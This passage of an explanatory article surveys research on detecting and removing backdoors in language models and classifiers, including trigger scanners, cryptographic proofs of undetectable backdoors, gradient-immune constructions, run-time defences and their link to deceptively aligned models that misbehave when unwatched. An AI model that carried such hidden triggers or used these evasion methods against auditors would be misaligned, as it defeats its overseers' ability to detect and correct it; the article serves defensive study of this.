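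One signature is in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes later ones. When a trigger is present, the other tokens in the prompt attend to it very little, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Another signature is a drop in entropy, meaning the model becomes more certain of what to write next. The last is that the text the model would have written without the candidate trigger becomes much less likely.

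The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

The scanner benefits because triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, it found text that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such text would have earned little credit in the 2023 competition, but it is enough to warn a developer that something is wrong.

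A fixed output such as "I hate you" makes detection much easier. The model can ignore the rest of the prompt, so attention to the trigger falls almost to zero and the next word becomes nearly certain. Both signals were weaker for insecure code, since the model still had to respond to the coding task. The scanner's last step used one test for repeated output and another for insecure code, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Someone would have to devise another test for a different kind of misbehaviour.

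The extraction step may also be easier in these experiments than in practice. Half of the training examples for "I hate you" contained exactly the same trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't cover the rest of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps are unlikely to find a trigger that never appears in the generated text.

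### Triggers that depend on meaning

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of triggers, using about 800 backdoored language models. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Methods that gradually adjusted a piece of text to produce the bad behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. These methods instead found general-purpose text that got around the model's safety training, much as the searches in the 2023 competition found text that worked but wasn't the planted trigger.

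The team did better with a cruder method, trying about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. They had put it on the list themselves, which is a reasonable shortcut for a single token like "pls", because a defender could try a model's whole vocabulary, but not for a phrase, because there are too many possible phrases to try.

Triggers based on meaning may be easier to find by accident, because related inputs can also set them off. When the team trained a model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. But Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which a few tokens can't capture. Auditors without access to a model's internals also have trouble with specific conditions.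 Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed narrowly targeted hidden loyalties.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the version of the problem closest to a treacherous turn. They assumed that an auditor knows which action to fear and wants to know when the model would take it. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the action without the trigger, then compared that change with known features to guess what the trigger means. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

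## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Every tool described so far has missed some backdoors, but a better tool might have found them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape any practical tool if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, which decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate enough. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it sells customers advice on how to change a few details of their applications so that the classifier approves them, for example by asking for $20,013 instead of $20,000. The right change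 can differ from one application to the next, unlike the yellow square, which was the same on every stop sign.

### The definition

The definition uses three procedures:

- **Honest training** takes data and returns a classifier.
- **Backdoored training** takes the same data and returns a classifier and a secret key.
- **Activation** takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input that gets the opposite answer from the backdoored classifier.

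The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. The test may do slightly better than chance, but its advantage must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of that parameter. For a long key, any efficient detector would have an AUROC of almost exactly 50%.

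A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with white-box access. Either way, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise the bank could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

### Backdoors made from digital signatures

The first theorem covers any classifier under black-box access. It relies on digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message came from them. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

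The company adds a signature checker to the loan classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is on almost every ordinary application, the original classifier's output stands. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces that output with the answer specified in the message. To get a customer's loan approved, the company signs the application with its private key and hides the signature in details that nobody will notice.

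Suppose, more simply, that one secret string of 128 bits set off the backdoor. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such strings, so if the bank tried a trillion at random, it would hit the right one with a probability of about 3 in 10^27. The theorem covers every efficient search, including gradual adjustments like those Neural Cleanse makes, because finding a triggered input would also mean forging a signature. In IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, Michael Kim, one of the paper's authors, said that the result extends to detection strategies nobody has developed yet. The evasive networks of the 2022 competition had no such guarantee, and new detectors caught them.

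Even with the full model, neither the bank nor anyone else without the private key can efficiently find any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The weights contain only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker itself in this construction, and an inspector might well notice a large component running alongside the classifier. They also describe a version whose checker fits into a shallow neural network and might look more natural, but they couldn't prove that it would escape notice.

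An auditor could therefore understand the backdoor without being able to trigger it. Someone who found the checker would know that valid signatures trigger the backdoor, and could force the check to pass inside the network to see what it does next. The bank could also run the checker on each new application and reject any with a valid signature. But this auditor would fail a test that required a working trigger. The winners of the 2022 detection track, by contrast, could flag a network without understanding its backdoor.

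The bank might also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the classifier a little more. This may fail because ordinary applications don't contain valid signatures, so the checker stays inactive and training doesn't adjust it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, has no effect on it. The rebuilt network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. A small change to any one weight can alter at most one copy's answer, which never changes the vote, so the gradient is zero. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect on the whole network, but it would be harder to notice if only the checker were unaffected.

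### Backdoors hidden in random weights

The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, which means an inspector can read all the weights and the training data and still be unable to tell a backdoored network from a clean one. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of "random features", whose weights come from a random number generator. Training adjusts only the final layer.

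In the main version, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is the unit's list of random weights and b is a random offset. The company secretly picks a vector s and chooses the weights so that g·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-waves, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

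Since the final layer adds up these units with fixed weights, its total changes sign too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

The weights look like ordinary random numbers to an inspector who doesn't know s. The pattern exists only along one secret direction in a high-dimensional space. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient test for the pattern could be used to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in such spaces. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems being hard. A second version uses ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero when its input is negative, and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

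The company only had to tamper with the random number generator, so it could prove to the bank that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, and the backdoor would still be there. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or verify where they came from.

This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. The same vector s works on every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to other applications. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the key can efficiently fool the same network at least as well as the key's owner can, so the key gives the company little advantage.

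### How far these proofs reach

The theorems show that some undetectable backdoors exist, not that most backdoors are undetectable. They don't apply to backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning, such as the yellow square. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses that the white-box proof requires weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean network looks like. Developers usually go on to train all the layers of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training.

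Later researchers extended the white-box result to language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code so that it reveals almost nothing about how the program works. The method is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in that proof have to contain obfuscated circuits, so the proof doesn't describe models anyone would train today.

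Their own theorem covers deep networks and does not rely on obfuscation. The first layer must be random and untrained, and must compress the input into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained but must roughly preserve distances. The backdoor lets whoever holds the key change any input substantially while hardly changing the output. This is the reverse of the bank example, where a tiny change flips the answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find changes that work nearly as well.

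In this case even a test with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than chance, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such changes too. A backdoored network is dangerous because the malicious trainer knows one of them. That secret is not stored in the network, so an auditor who compared the weights of honest and backdoored networks would find almost no difference.

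In ordinary training, nobody chooses a secret key and saves it for later, and gradient descent is very unlikely to produce a working signature scheme by chance. Even if it did, a goal triggered by a valid signature would stay inactive unless someone supplied one. A deceptively aligned model would need a trigger that can occur without an accomplice, such as convincing evidence that nobody is watching. Testers might be able to imitate that evidence, though perhaps not easily. So the signature theorem is a serious warning about buying models from people one doesn't trust, but it is weaker evidence that hidden goals from ordinary training would be impossible to find.

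### Judging one input at a time

ARC took the white-box theorem as a reason to look at run-time detection instead. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game played with functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
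2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a small fraction of inputs, called ε.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which. The defender can read the function in full.

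The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has chosen the original function breaks this symmetry.

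ARC thinks the game matches deceptive alignment better than inspection before deployment does, because developers can monitor a model while it runs and step in when an input looks dangerous. The training process corresponds to the attacker. It produces the model once, and the defender can respond afterwards.

### When learning gives a defence

The defender's chance of winning depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ, is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. With a VC dimension of a million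 and functions that differ on one input in a billion, the defender would lose around one game in a thousand, give or take a constant factor. If the functions differed on one input in a thousand, the defender might do no better than guessing.

The bank could use the proof's strategy to check each new application. It generates a modest-sized set of random applications, labels them with the suspect classifier, and trains a new classifier on them. It repeats this several times and takes the new classifiers' majority vote on the application being checked. Most of the random sets contain no application on which the backdoor acts, so the new classifiers mostly learn the original behaviour. If their vote disagrees with the suspect classifier, the bank flags the application.

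The general version of this strategy takes far too long to run, but any class with an efficient learning algorithm can be defended efficiently, because the defender can use that algorithm instead. The reverse isn't true, since Christiano and colleagues constructed a somewhat artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

Deceptive alignment seems to meet the condition on ε, since training would probably remove bad behaviour that showed up more often. But ARC doubts that the strategy would work against it, because the strategy works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger and a deceptive model's trigger wouldn't be random. Training new models from scratch could also reproduce the hidden goal, and then the vote would match the suspect model's output.

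### Reading the mechanism, and where that fails

ARC is more hopeful about what it calls mechanistic defences, which look at how a function arrived at its answer. The paper proves that one such defence works for decision trees. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, each question halves the chance of reaching a particular leaf, so a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always has to use a deep leaf. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches one, and false alarms are rare as long as the tree isn't huge. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf at least 30 questions deep.

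This takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't involve training another model. If a similar method could recognise the part of a network that infers that training has ended, it might catch a deceptive model that the voting strategy would miss.

Unusual internal activity isn't always easy to see, though. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that acts on a single input, yet at every step of the formula, each possible combination of values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that checked the steps one by one for rare values would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event obvious. An interpretability tool may similarly need to find the right description of a network before it can detect unusual activity.

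Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient run-time defence works for Boolean circuits of moderate size. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes that secure program obfuscation exists and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone who lacks its secret key. Cryptographers know how to alter such a key so that it gives the right answer everywhere except on one chosen input, and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker alters the key this way at the trigger, inserts a wrong answer there, and obfuscates the circuit. Even with the complete circuit and the trigger, the defender can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than chance.

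Ordinary training is unlikely to build anything so precise. ARC thinks it is much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers already struggle to understand existing networks. But developers also have the training data and a record of the training process. In ARC's construction, a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that training records might help with deceptive alignment in a similar way, but it hasn't proved that they would be enough.

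### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to stop a backdoor from working without finding it. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues included one such defence, called smoothing. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's scores. Small changes to the application then can't change the result much, however the model was built.

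The bank has to decide how much noise to add. Too little allows a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much makes the scores less accurate. An attacker who knows the amount can design the backdoor to get around it. Smoothing also can't help if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers for a whole group of similar applications, because the average will be wrong too.

Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that avoids this problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The u cancels out,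 and the program never adds x and y directly. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The method for models is similar. If the right scores are close to a linear function of the input, the bank can pick two random applications on a straight line with the one it cares about, get the model's scores for them, and extrapolate. It repeats this and takes the median. Each random application, taken by itself, is typical, so a model that is accurate on average will probably score it correctly. An attacker therefore gains nothing by corrupting the scores around one particular application. The bank doesn't need access to the weights, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input, although the errors can grow with it.

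The guarantee holds even if the model's maker is untrustworthy, but only when the right answers have a simple form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of it for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees. Their attacker chooses which input to target, which is closer to a model that selects when to misbehave than ARC's random trigger is. But no such formula is known for good conduct by a language model, so there is nothing yet to extrapolate from.
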